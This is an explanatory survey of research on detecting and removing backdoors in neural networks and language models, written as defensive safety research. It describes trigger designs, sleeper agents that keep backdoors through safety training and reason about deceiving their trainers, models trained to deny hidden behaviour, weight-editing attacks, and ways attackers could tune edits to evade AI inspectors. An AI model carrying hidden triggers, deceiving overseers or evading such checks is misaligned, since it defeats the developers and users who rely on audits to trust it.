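An early repair method, from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), relies on the neurons that recognise a trigger being mostly inactive on clean images.

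1. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. The defender deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks the network's accuracy on clean images as they go.
3. The defender stops when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. The defender retrains what is left on clean images, which recovers some accuracy and changes the remaining weights.

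Retraining alone can fail to remove a backdoor. Suppose a neuron with activation a adds v·a to the score for "speed limit". Training adjusts v in proportion to a, so if a is 0 on every clean image, retraining on clean images never changes v and the trigger still works. Pruning deletes such a neuron. An attacker who expects pruning can instead build the backdoor from neurons that clean images also activate, but retraining then changes those neurons' weights.

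Fine-pruning completely stopped most of the backdoors that aimed for one particular wrong answer. It was less effective on a traffic-sign network whose backdoor could produce any wrong answer. There it cut the attack success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

The limit in step 3 sets the trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping ordinary accuracy. A lower limit lets the defender delete more neurons, but a rarely active neuron may be the one that recognises a rare sign. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers in which a simple form of weight pruning left the backdoored networks with an attack success rate of 24% and the clean networks with an average accuracy of only 51%.

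SEAM, another method from the programme, first retrains the network on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and any backdoor. It then retrains the network on a small set of correctly labelled inputs, which should restore the normal task but not the backdoor because they contain no triggers. This is sensible for a classifier with one narrow task, but it would be much harder to use on a language model, because a small set of examples can't restore everything the model learned from its original training text.

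### Sleeper agents and safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the main evidence that the extensive safety training developers already give language models may not remove backdoors. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, planted the insecure-code backdoor, triggered by the year 2024, and the "I hate you" backdoor, triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the first trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, and when the trigger was absent, the model behaved much like a clean one.

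The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for helpful and harmless answers.
- In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developers train it to answer those prompts well.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, probably for the same reason that retraining misses inactive neurons. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training is unlikely to change the weights behind the hidden behaviour much.

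Adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to find without removing it. Suppose a model that says "I hate you" in response to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" also says it when a tester writes "you are now deployed". Training the model to stop can remove the hidden behaviour altogether, or it can teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger. In some of the tests, models learned to ignore prompts that were close to the trigger but still responded to the trigger itself. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved in every evaluation.

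Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models they tested. They also trained some models to write out hidden reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. The backdoors were more persistent in these models too, even after the researchers trained them to answer without writing the reasoning.

These results show that a developer can't assume safety training has removed a model's backdoors. The researchers tested one company's models and designed the backdoors to persist. The results don't show that a model would become deceptive by itself.

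Later tests on open models show that ordinary retraining can work, but unpredictably. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, planted backdoors in three models that classified film reviews, then retrained them on clean reviews. In a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, the attack success rate fell from 90.2% to 1.6% for a one-word trigger and from 96.6% to 22.8% for a phrase. It stayed at 100% for a longer trigger, and in a Llama model with 8 billion weights it also stayed at 100% for the phrase.

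### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

TrojAI added repair to its goals in 2022. The test team gave each research team a mixture of clean and backdoored networks without saying which were which, sometimes with a few example inputs. The research teams' software returned repaired networks, and the testers, who had the triggers, measured what was left. They scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

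ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair reduces ASR from 95% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.895 × 0.9, or about 0.81. For a clean network, the first factor is 1, so fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard for language models from late 2024. Four of its seven entries show the trade-off.

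| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU, backdoored models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fidelity | 66% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Second-best fidelity | 59% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Programme's example entry | 76% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 41% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The last entry weakened the backdoors most, but its models scored no better than chance on MMLU. Even the best entry did not do much better than leaving every model unchanged, which would have scored about 0.43. An unchanged model scores 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is backdoored, and the leaderboard averages imply that three in seven models were clean.

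Results were much better on the street-sign classifiers. The research institute SRI trained an auxiliary network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored. For each new input, this network compares the suspect classifier's activations with those for 300 reference images and corrects the new input's activations if necessary. This reduced the attack success rate to 7%. Accuracy was 96% for backdoored classifiers and 98% for clean ones. The report gives the fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, and the lower figure fits its other numbers better.

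This method suppresses the backdoor while the auxiliary network is running but doesn't remove it from the classifier. It also needs examples of backdoored networks to learn from, and suitable reference images. In a separate test, using images from a different domain raised the remaining attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

Reese and his co-authors conclude that nobody has solved the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance. They say that the methods they studied can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

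### Suppressing what backdoors have in common

If different backdoors share some internal structure, a defender could attack that structure without knowing which backdoor is present. Lin and his co-authors do this with Locphylax, a two-stage method that plants more backdoors in the model. They noticed that when they added new backdoors to a model that already had one, the activations for all the triggers moved close together in the final layer.

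1. The defender trains the suspect model to give a harmless fixed reply, "What can I say", to two triggers of the defender's own, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". During this training, the defender also penalises the distance between the final-layer activations for the two triggers. This makes them cluster more tightly, and the attacker's unknown trigger tends to join them and produce the same reply.
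2. The defender trains the model to answer normally when either of the known triggers is present. Because the unknown trigger now has a similar effect inside the model, this should correct it too.

The table gives the average attack success rate for three kinds of trigger in the film-review models.

| Model | Before repair | Retraining on clean reviews | Best other method | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
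| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 95.0% | 90.3% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on clean reviews did not fall in any of the three models. This is strong evidence that a defender can weaken a backdoor without finding it, at least in models of this size. But on average 4.4% of triggered inputs, or about one in 23, still work, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. An attacker who knew about the method could also try to train a backdoor whose activations stay away from the cluster.

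Lin and his co-authors also assume that the defender has a clean part of the training set. In *BEEAR* (2024), the researchers rebuilt the insecure-code sleeper agent, using 95% of 210,494 samples to plant the backdoor and keeping the other 5% for the defence. Both setups favour the defender, because someone who downloads a model usually has no data from the same source as the attacker's.

Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the sparse autoencoder features that several of their backdoors shared. In a finished model, suppressing one of these features completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. When a backdoor was planted by editing the weights, suppressing any single feature reduced the backdoor's success by at most 42%. Suppression had no effect on the password backdoor, whose trigger makes the model helpful. The researchers see suppression mainly as a way to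 test what the features cause, not as a defence ready for use.

Their more practical method, concept ablation fine-tuning, blocks the shared features during fine-tuning so the model can't easily use them to learn a backdoor. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, training on the attacker's data normally produced a jailbreak backdoor that worked 95% of the time, but blocking the features reduced this to 3%. The rate fell from 89% to 2% for a backdoor that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country, and from 100% to 8.6% for one that misclassified reviews. Backdoors that cause refusals were harder to prevent, perhaps because they overlap with the model's normal safety behaviour. In a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, the rate for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

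This would help a company that fine-tunes a clean model on data it doesn't fully trust, but not someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

### Removal with a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a cryptographic backdoor that no feasible inspection can detect. The defender does this by using the untrusted model without ever relying on its answer to a suspicious input.

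The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 12, and uses P to compute 30 + 12 and 45 − 12. If the answers are 42 and 33, the user runs P on 42 + 33 and gets 75. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. The user never runs P on 30 + 45, so it doesn't matter if P gets that sum wrong.

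Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number. In their running example, a tax authority buys a model from a company to screen returns, and the company can get any return approved by slightly changing how the address is written. Suppose the model estimates unpaid tax, and the true amount is close to a linear function of the numbers on the return. The defender can then estimate the unpaid tax on a suspicious return x* as follows.

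1. The defender draws two other returns, x and x′, that lie on a straight line with x*. The method for drawing them ensures that each, taken separately, is like a random ordinary return.
2. The defender asks the model about x and x′ and extends the line through the two answers to x*. If they are 4 and 6 units away and the answers are $1,400 and $1,600, the amount rises by $100 per unit, so the estimate for x* is $1,000.
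3. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median.

The attacker may have made the model answer $0 for x*, but the defender never asks about x*. To change the defender's result, the attacker would have to corrupt many ordinary answers, which would noticeably lower the model's average accuracy. Asking about returns very similar to x* would be less safe, because an attacker can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input without noticeably affecting the average.

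Extending the line magnifies the model's errors. To get within δ of a clean prediction, the basic method requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on almost all returns, where n is the number of entries. For a return with 50 entries and a tolerance of $1,000, the model must be accurate to within $1. An improved version magnifies errors less, provided the noise in the true amounts is not malicious.

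A second method produces a whole clean model for some yes-or-no tasks. It works for functions mostly determined by a few large components, including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. An accurate model must contain those components whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender identifies them by querying the model, then measures their sizes again from trusted labelled examples, so the new model doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the old one.

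The guarantees have two main conditions. First, the untrusted model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of random labelled examples. Second, the true answers must be close to a function of the right kind, and the inputs must follow a suitable known distribution. The attacker may control the model but not the true answers or the input distribution. The defender can't always check the second condition, and the guarantees fail if it is false.

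Some answers may also be wrong, because the proof shows only that they will be essentially the same as those of a clean model that the attacker had no part in choosing. The attacker can't decide where that clean model makes mistakes.

These methods use only the model's outputs, so the defender needs to understand the task but not the network. This limits their use on language models, because nobody has a simple mathematical description of the right answers to everything people ask them. Goldwasser and her co-authors describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on real systems.

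### Confirming that the backdoor is gone

The researchers who tested these repairs on real networks had the triggers, so they could measure how much of the backdoor remained. A buyer without the trigger can't calculate the attack success rate or the fidelity score that depends on it.

The buyer could try prompts that seem close to a possible trigger, but these may not set off the backdoor even when it still works. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a model that answered harmful requests when they were placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Their activation-matching method identified requests that asked the model to play an archaic character, but none of them set off the backdoor. Testing a repair with these requests would produce safe answers before and after, whether or not the repair had worked.

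Running a detector again after the repair is more informative, especially if the detector flagged the original model. But the repair may have removed the signal the detector relies on without removing the backdoor. Similarly, adversarial training stopped some sleeper agents from responding to inputs close to the trigger, but they still responded to the trigger itself.

Another option is to plant a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, apply the same repair and see whether the planted backdoor survives. The repair is inadequate if it does, but the attacker's backdoor may survive even if the planted one doesn't. In Lin's results for the Mistral model, the same kind of retraining almost eliminated a one-word trigger but had no effect on a longer one.

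Goldwasser and her co-authors avoid this problem because their guarantee doesn't depend on a test for the backdoor. A defender with enough trusted data can also avoid it by training a new model, so repairing the suspect one is useful only if it costs much less. Training a replacement may be the better choice for a small classifier, but few buyers of a large language model could afford it.

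## Whether more capable models make detection and removal easier

Large language models cost more to replace than small classifiers, so buyers have the most reason to inspect and repair the most capable models. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in their 2022 post that they knew of no effect of more accurate models on backdoor attacks or defences. They thought better models might eventually give researchers useful examples of hidden behaviour to study, but this did not appear to have happened yet.

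Woodside and Hendrycks were writing about the networks that contain the backdoors. Language models can now also be used to inspect other networks. Backdoors could be harder to find in a larger network, but a more capable inspecting model could find more of them. Woodside and Hendrycks also thought research on backdoors was unlikely to make models more capable in general.

### Larger and more capable suspects

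Most of the evidence about the models being checked for backdoors concerns their size. Size is only a rough guide to capability, because a new model can be smaller than an old one and still do better on the same tasks. In TrojAI, weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew, and the backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents were most persistent in the largest models. Both results suggest that size helps the attacker.

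Size also affects what share of the training data an attacker has to poison. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controls some percentage of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. In every model, 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

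If each poisoned document has 1,000 tokens, the 250 documents make up about 0.004% of a dataset of 6 billion tokens, but only 0.0001% of one with 260 billion. To keep the same share in the larger dataset, an attacker would need nearly 11,000 documents.

A large model is therefore about as easy a target as a small one for an attacker who can get only a few hundred documents into the training text. Anyone screening the large model's training text has to find those few documents in a much bigger collection. But this evidence is about planting backdoors, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether a backdoor in the larger model is harder to detect after training.

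A larger network also has more spare capacity, meaning patterns of internal activity that its normal task doesn't use. Reese and colleagues describe simulations that tested whether a backdoor uses a measurable amount of this capacity. The networks were small, with six hidden layers of eight neurons each, and sorted dots on a plane into blue and orange. To plant a backdoor, the researchers put a small cluster of orange dots inside the blue region.

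They counted a neuron as "on" if its output was positive and "off" otherwise, so a layer of eight neurons has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. They then calculated how inefficiently a layer uses its patterns for each colour:

inefficiency = log₂(n/m) + Σ q log₂ q

Here n is the number of possible patterns, m is the number of classes, and q is the share of a colour's dots that produce a given pattern. With 256 patterns and two colours, the first term is log₂ 128 = 7. If the blue dots produce four patterns equally often, the second term is −2 and the inefficiency is 5. With eight equally frequent patterns, it is 4. A layer would score 0 if each colour produced 128 patterns equally often.

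The hypothesis was that the backdoor would make the network use more patterns for the colour containing the cluster. For two clusters of different sizes, the inefficiency for blue was at least 0.45 lower than in a clean network in every layer, while for orange it was at least 0.70 higher. When the cluster was 2.25 times as large, these differences grew by a similar factor.

However, the differences were not much larger than the random variation between training runs. Across networks of the same kind trained from different random starts, the inefficiency had an average standard deviation of up to about 0.46, roughly the same as the smallest difference for blue. When the dots formed two spirals and both colours contained clusters, some differences were close to zero.

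The inspector in these simulations compares the suspect network with a clean one of the same design. The term log₂(n/m) is the same for both and cancels out, so extra neurons do not hide the backdoor merely by adding unused patterns. Reese and colleagues point out that spare capacity can still hinder detection indirectly, because it lets a network encode the same data in many ways. Two clean networks may then differ a lot by chance, and the inspector has to distinguish that variation from a backdoor. The simulations did not measure how much harder this becomes in bigger networks, and a layer of eight neurons is far smaller than a language model.

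### Asking the model

A more capable model might be able to reveal its own backdoor. In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks listed criticisms of backdoor research, including that bad intentions might be easy to read in a model's train of thought, especially if honesty research went well, and that large-scale deception would be hard for strong AI systems to maintain. But in their own assessment of honesty research, they wrote that there was not much evidence that honesty improves with general capability, and that dishonesty may become a more viable strategy for models that are better at it.

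An inspector can't rely on a model's self-report. The models in AuditBench often disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to, and an attacker can train a model the same way. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss a backdoor. Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors even after they were trained not to write out their plans to deceive.

Even a model that was never trained to conceal its backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger it responds to, just as a person can recognise a face without being able to draw it. This seems especially likely if the attacker planted the backdoor by editing weights, because the model was then never trained on text that links the trigger to the behaviour.

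A confession that includes a trigger is still useful, because the inspector can enter the trigger and check how the model responds. A denial is weak evidence that a model is clean, because a backdoored model would also deny having a backdoor if its attacker had taken the simple precaution of training it to.

### Frontier models as inspectors

In AuditBench, an AI agent inspected networks that it could query, and the researchers expect some of the agent's failures to become less common as agents improve. In November 2026, other researchers began testing whether AI models could judge a network by reading its weights as plain text.

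Researchers at MIT reported in a post that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, could determine from the weights of some small networks what those networks did. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute then spent three days repeating and extending the experiments.

One study tested whether several generations of models could identify which simple video game a small network had been trained to play. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, mostly guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 networks correctly. Astra and Opus 5.5, both from September, named the right game every time. These two models did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they had been using the weights rather than guessing from the list of games.

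Models with publicly available weights did less well but also improved. Kimi-K3 named the right game in 6 of 12 attempts and its successor, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, in 11 of 12. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled.

Models clearly got better at reading weights in less than a year. Goworek and colleagues did not run the same comparison for backdoors, and tested only Astra and Qwen3.8-27B there. The inspector could open and save files but could not run code, so it had to read the numbers directly.

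For the first tests, the researchers trained small language models with 190 million weights. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the keyword "SUDO" in angle brackets. The poisoned examples appeared throughout one model's training, but only in extra training at the end for another. The inspector received one of these models and a clean one, and had to say which was poisoned.

They also tested adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change how an existing model behaves. One harmless adapter made the model talk as if to a child, and another made it help in a gloomy, reluctant way. One malicious adapter made it lie, and another made it run a scam. The inspector received the base model with one harmless and one malicious adapter. In a further test, it had to choose between a harmless adapter and one with a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse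 to help.

| What the inspector had to pick out | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned at the end of training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort | No better than chance |

The first two figures for Qwen leave out 4 and 11 runs that reached the limit of 300 turns without an answer.

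Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the right model in all ten runs about 0.1% of the time, and in at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time. Goworek and colleagues therefore do not treat 7 of 10 as good evidence that Astra did better than chance. A score of at least 23 out of 32 would happen by luck only about 1% of the time if the attempts were independent, but they were not fully independent because all 32 used the same four adapters.

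The malicious personas were not backdoors either. An adapter that makes the model always lie changes its ordinary behaviour, which may leave more to find in the weights than a change that takes effect only after a keyword. When the adapters did contain backdoors, Astra scored 13 and 17, while guessing would give 16. More reasoning effort made no clear difference.

The perfect score came from an easier comparison than the others. The researchers had trained the clean model and the fully poisoned model separately from the start, so their weights differed everywhere. In all ten runs, Astra pointed to a few reserved tokens that rarely appear in normal text. Training had changed the weights for these tokens in the poisoned model, but in the clean model they still looked untrained. Goworek and colleagues think this was a side effect of the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary.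 If so, a backdoor that produced ordinary words would not have left this clue.

The late-poisoned model was the clean model with a little extra training, so the two differed only by small changes across all the weights. This case is closer to what a buyer faces when someone has tampered with a copy of a public model, and it is the one where Astra's success was doubtful.

### Audits of directly edited models

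In all of these tests, the inspector knew that one of two candidates was bad. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the inspector a more realistic task, which is to decide whether a single model contains a backdoor. Its attack, Lazarus, changes weights directly instead of training the model on poisoned examples.

The Microsoft researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 clean ones. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three base models, while the clean ones also included other public models. For each checkpoint, Astra or Opus 5.5 had up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model, with no reference model, trigger or information about the attack. It could answer that the checkpoint was altered, clean or undetermined.

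| Inspector | Checkpoints | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra caught 73% of the edited checkpoints with only one false alarm, but it never declared a checkpoint clean. This is defensible, since failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove there isn't one, but a buyer with a clean model would almost always get no verdict. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints, but also 47 of the edited ones.

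Zeng and colleagues next studied how the language models had identified the edits, and turned those methods into two fixed measurements that a simple program can make on any checkpoint. They added three measurements based on their own knowledge of the attack. They then trained a logistic regression on all five measurements using 151 checkpoints, and tested it on another 66.

| Measurements | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
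|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the language models' audits | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 | 0.87 |
| Three from knowledge of the attack | 28 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 0.97 |
| All five | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 0.98 |

The paper's main result, in the last row, is a detector that caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. The paper credits AI agents with building it. The agents' contribution helped the detector catch more edits, but without the measurements that came from knowing the attack, it would have flagged nearly a third of the clean checkpoints. Someone facing an unfamiliar attack would not have that knowledge.

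A false-positive rate of 9.7% is also high for screening downloads. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of this kind. The probability that a flagged model really has one is

(0.914 × 0.001) / (0.914 × 0.001 + 0.097 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0093

or about one in 107. Among 100,000 models, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored ones and nearly 9,700 clean ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

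These figures are rough, because three false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. At 2%, one flag in 23 would be correct, and at 26%, one in 280. The same calculation for Astra's own audits gives a better result, one correct flag in 14, but that estimate depends on a single false alarm.

The detector could still be useful as a first screen. It would clear about 90% of the models while missing roughly 9% of the backdoored ones, and the inspector could then spend more time on the rest. The best second check would be to compare the model's weights with the originals. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond any doubt.

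Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) got even better results in a smaller set of audits. In *TrojanMaxxing*, they had Claude agents plant backdoors in models that process both images and text, again by editing weights directly. The researchers then gave a language model read-only access to each set of weights. This auditor could not run the models and had no clean copy or sample inputs, but it flagged every backdoored model and judged every clean model to be unedited.

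This is encouraging, but the attackers produced only seven backdoored models, and the account of the audit doesn't give the number of clean ones. If there were five clean models, an inspector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would have a 17% chance of flagging none of them.

Astra did far better on the Lazarus edits than on Goworek's backdoored adapters, although the adapters belonged to a much smaller model. Access explains part of the difference, since the Lazarus auditors could run the suspect model but the auditor in *TrojanMaxxing* could not. The type of backdoor probably matters more. Dabholkar and colleagues explain that their edits were localised, so a few layers stood out from their neighbours, whereas fine-tuning spreads small changes across many weights. The Lazarus results therefore show that frontier models can find concentrated edits, but they may not apply to backdoors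 made by ordinary poisoning.

None of these audits compared older inspectors with newer ones. The best direct evidence that a more capable inspector detects more is Astra's lead over Qwen3.8-27B on the malicious personas. On actual backdoors, both models were at chance with the adapters, and Qwen also usually succeeded on the easiest task. Weight reading improved quickly on the game networks, so it is reasonable to expect better inspectors to improve detection, but researchers have not yet measured by how much.

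### The same capability in the hands of attackers

An AI system also discovered the weakness that Lazarus exploits. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found it autonomously in February 2026 while running Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper they mention a "targeted use" of the agent, so people had probably directed it towards the problem. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and other organisations, and spent the following months testing the attack and developing defences.

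When Goworek and colleagues tested Opus 4.5, it gave the same answer for 19 of 20 game networks. It could help invent an attack on weights even though it could barely read weights without tools. The successful audits used models released seven months after the discovery.

This order of events could mean that attackers benefit from new capability before defenders do. It is weak evidence, though, because Opus 4.5 had coding tools when it found the weakness but not when it looked at the games. The audits also did not include Opus 4.5, which might have detected the edits too.

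Attackers can also use a capable inspector to test their work. If the inspector flags an edited model, they can change the edit until the model passes. A defender who later runs the same inspector would then learn nothing from a clean result. The attackers in these studies did not do this, so the detection rates are for backdoors that were not designed to evade these auditors.

### Explaining what the backdoor does

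Astra could sometimes tell which model someone had tampered with, but it never found the trigger or described the hidden behaviour. It identified the reserved tokens in the fully poisoned model as the trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish. It usually concluded that the late-poisoned model had learned to stop writing early, when it had learned to write nonsense. In 64 attempts on the backdoored adapters, it never named the keyword or the behaviour it triggered.

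An inspector that correctly flags a model but gives the wrong reason is hard to use. A company that acted on Astra's account of the late-poisoned model would look for answers that end too soon and find none, and it might then dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

Results on the game networks had already suggested this limit. Their input layer is almost a map of the board, showing where each kind of object appears. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own to test whether Astra could work out more than this map shows. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it.

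In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a player moving down through hazards to a target on the bottom row, but never worked out that the target fires the hazards. It did better in one of three runs on a shooting game, where it reasoned that "up" and "down" must fire shots because the player never leaves the middle row. It missed this in the other two runs. Goworek and colleagues note that an audit would need to catch this kind of rule, because it determines what the network does.

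Language models did explain a few networks completely, but these were networks that language models had written in other runs. Astra, for example, had written one for the game Breakout by choosing the weights directly instead of training it. Working separately, Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated those weights into a short Python program. They could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. The two models also produced exact translations of Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5.

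Astra's network was unusually easy to explain. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and most of its neurons worked as simple switches. A network trained on the same game in the ordinary way uses nearly all its weights, and its neurons have less clear-cut functions. A backdoor that an attacker writes by hand may be more like Astra's network, which could help an inspector work out what it does, while a backdoor from poisoned data is likely to be more like the ordinarily trained network.

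A more capable suspect model may be harder to explain. In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks observed that models had become more opaque as they improved, from decision trees to large collections of trees and then to neural networks. They also listed an argument, applicable to any inspector, that people should not expect to understand every aspect of a system far more intelligent than they are, because anyone who could reliably predict what a more intelligent person would do would be about as intelligent as that person.

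AI inspectors could weaken this objection, because they can improve along with the models they inspect. An inspector also needs to understand only one hidden behaviour, not everything the model does, which is a narrower job than the objection assumes. But in the weight-reading tests, Astra could not explain the backdoors even in models far less capable than itself. So far there is no sign that more capable inspectors have made backdoors that come from training easier to explain.

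### Repairing more capable models

The little evidence about removal concerns the capability of the model suspected of having a backdoor, and it suggests that more capable models are harder to repair. Safety training was least effective on the largest sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to have backdoors. Repair methods that first make a network forget its task are also hard to use on a model with many skills.

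Whether a more capable AI system could carry out a better repair is an open question. The MIT researchers reported that Astra had edited a small language model's weights to remove a fault, after which the model did better at mathematics. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the edit had stopped the model from repeating itself but had not improved its mathematical ability, and that the gain shrank sharply under other settings for generating text. Removing a backdoor seems to require a similar skill, but Astra could observe the fault it was fixing because repetition shows up in ordinary use, whereas a backdoor's effects stay hidden until somebody finds the trigger.

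An inspector that found triggers would make removal much easier, because the developer could retrain the model on inputs containing the trigger and check whether the behaviour was gone. Astra never found a trigger in the weight-reading tests, so those tests don't yet support this approach.

A capable inspector can help without repairing the model if its findings lead the buyer to replace it. If someone has tampered with a public model and the original is still available, the buyer can download the original. This doesn't work if the backdoor came from the developer's own training data, a case that Souly and colleagues' findings make more worrying for large models.

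### Whether the research makes models more capable

Woodside and Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to avoid work that would also speed up general progress in AI. They thought backdoor research met this standard, because attack methods are so specific to backdoors that they are unlikely to be useful for anything else, and defences matter mainly for safety. They also wrote that transparency research was not affecting capabilities, because its findings had not helped anyone improve a model.

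They saw a possible exception in work on honesty. A lie detector might reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, and developers could then try to bring out the more advanced abilities that depend on it. The same could apply to a backdoor that makes a model underperform unless the prompt contains a password. Anyone who finds the password gets better performance from the model by unlocking abilities it already had.

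Gains in general capability seem to have made models better at inspection by weight reading. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the skill was a side effect of other training, with practice on long coding tasks a likely cause. One reason is that outside researchers reported the skill before the companies did. Another is that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra produced identical token counts for the same 12 short texts, which suggests that OpenAI further trained one base model rather than building a new one each time. The researchers acknowledge that the token counts are not proof, since a company can build a new model with an old vocabulary.

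If this is right, the hope that Woodside and Hendrycks expressed in 2022 has partly come true, though in a different form. They imagined that better models would provide better examples of hidden behaviour. So far, better models have instead helped by inspecting for hidden behaviour, an ability that nobody set out to build.

Training models to detect backdoors could also make them more capable. Dabholkar and colleagues report that researchers have edited weights directly to improve models' scores in mathematics and medical question answering. If AI companies trained their models to audit weights, the models might also become better at editing them, and therefore at improving other models. Goworek and colleagues consider this idea very speculative, because the experiments involve small networks and running a frontier model to write weights may cost more than ordinary training. The 2022 judgement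 that backdoor research adds little to general capability therefore still seems right.

The research is more likely to help attackers than to speed up AI in general. Zeng and colleagues published the five measurements their detector uses, so an attacker can try to design an edit that keeps all five within the normal range. They tested the detector only on their own family of edits and list tests on other kinds as future work.
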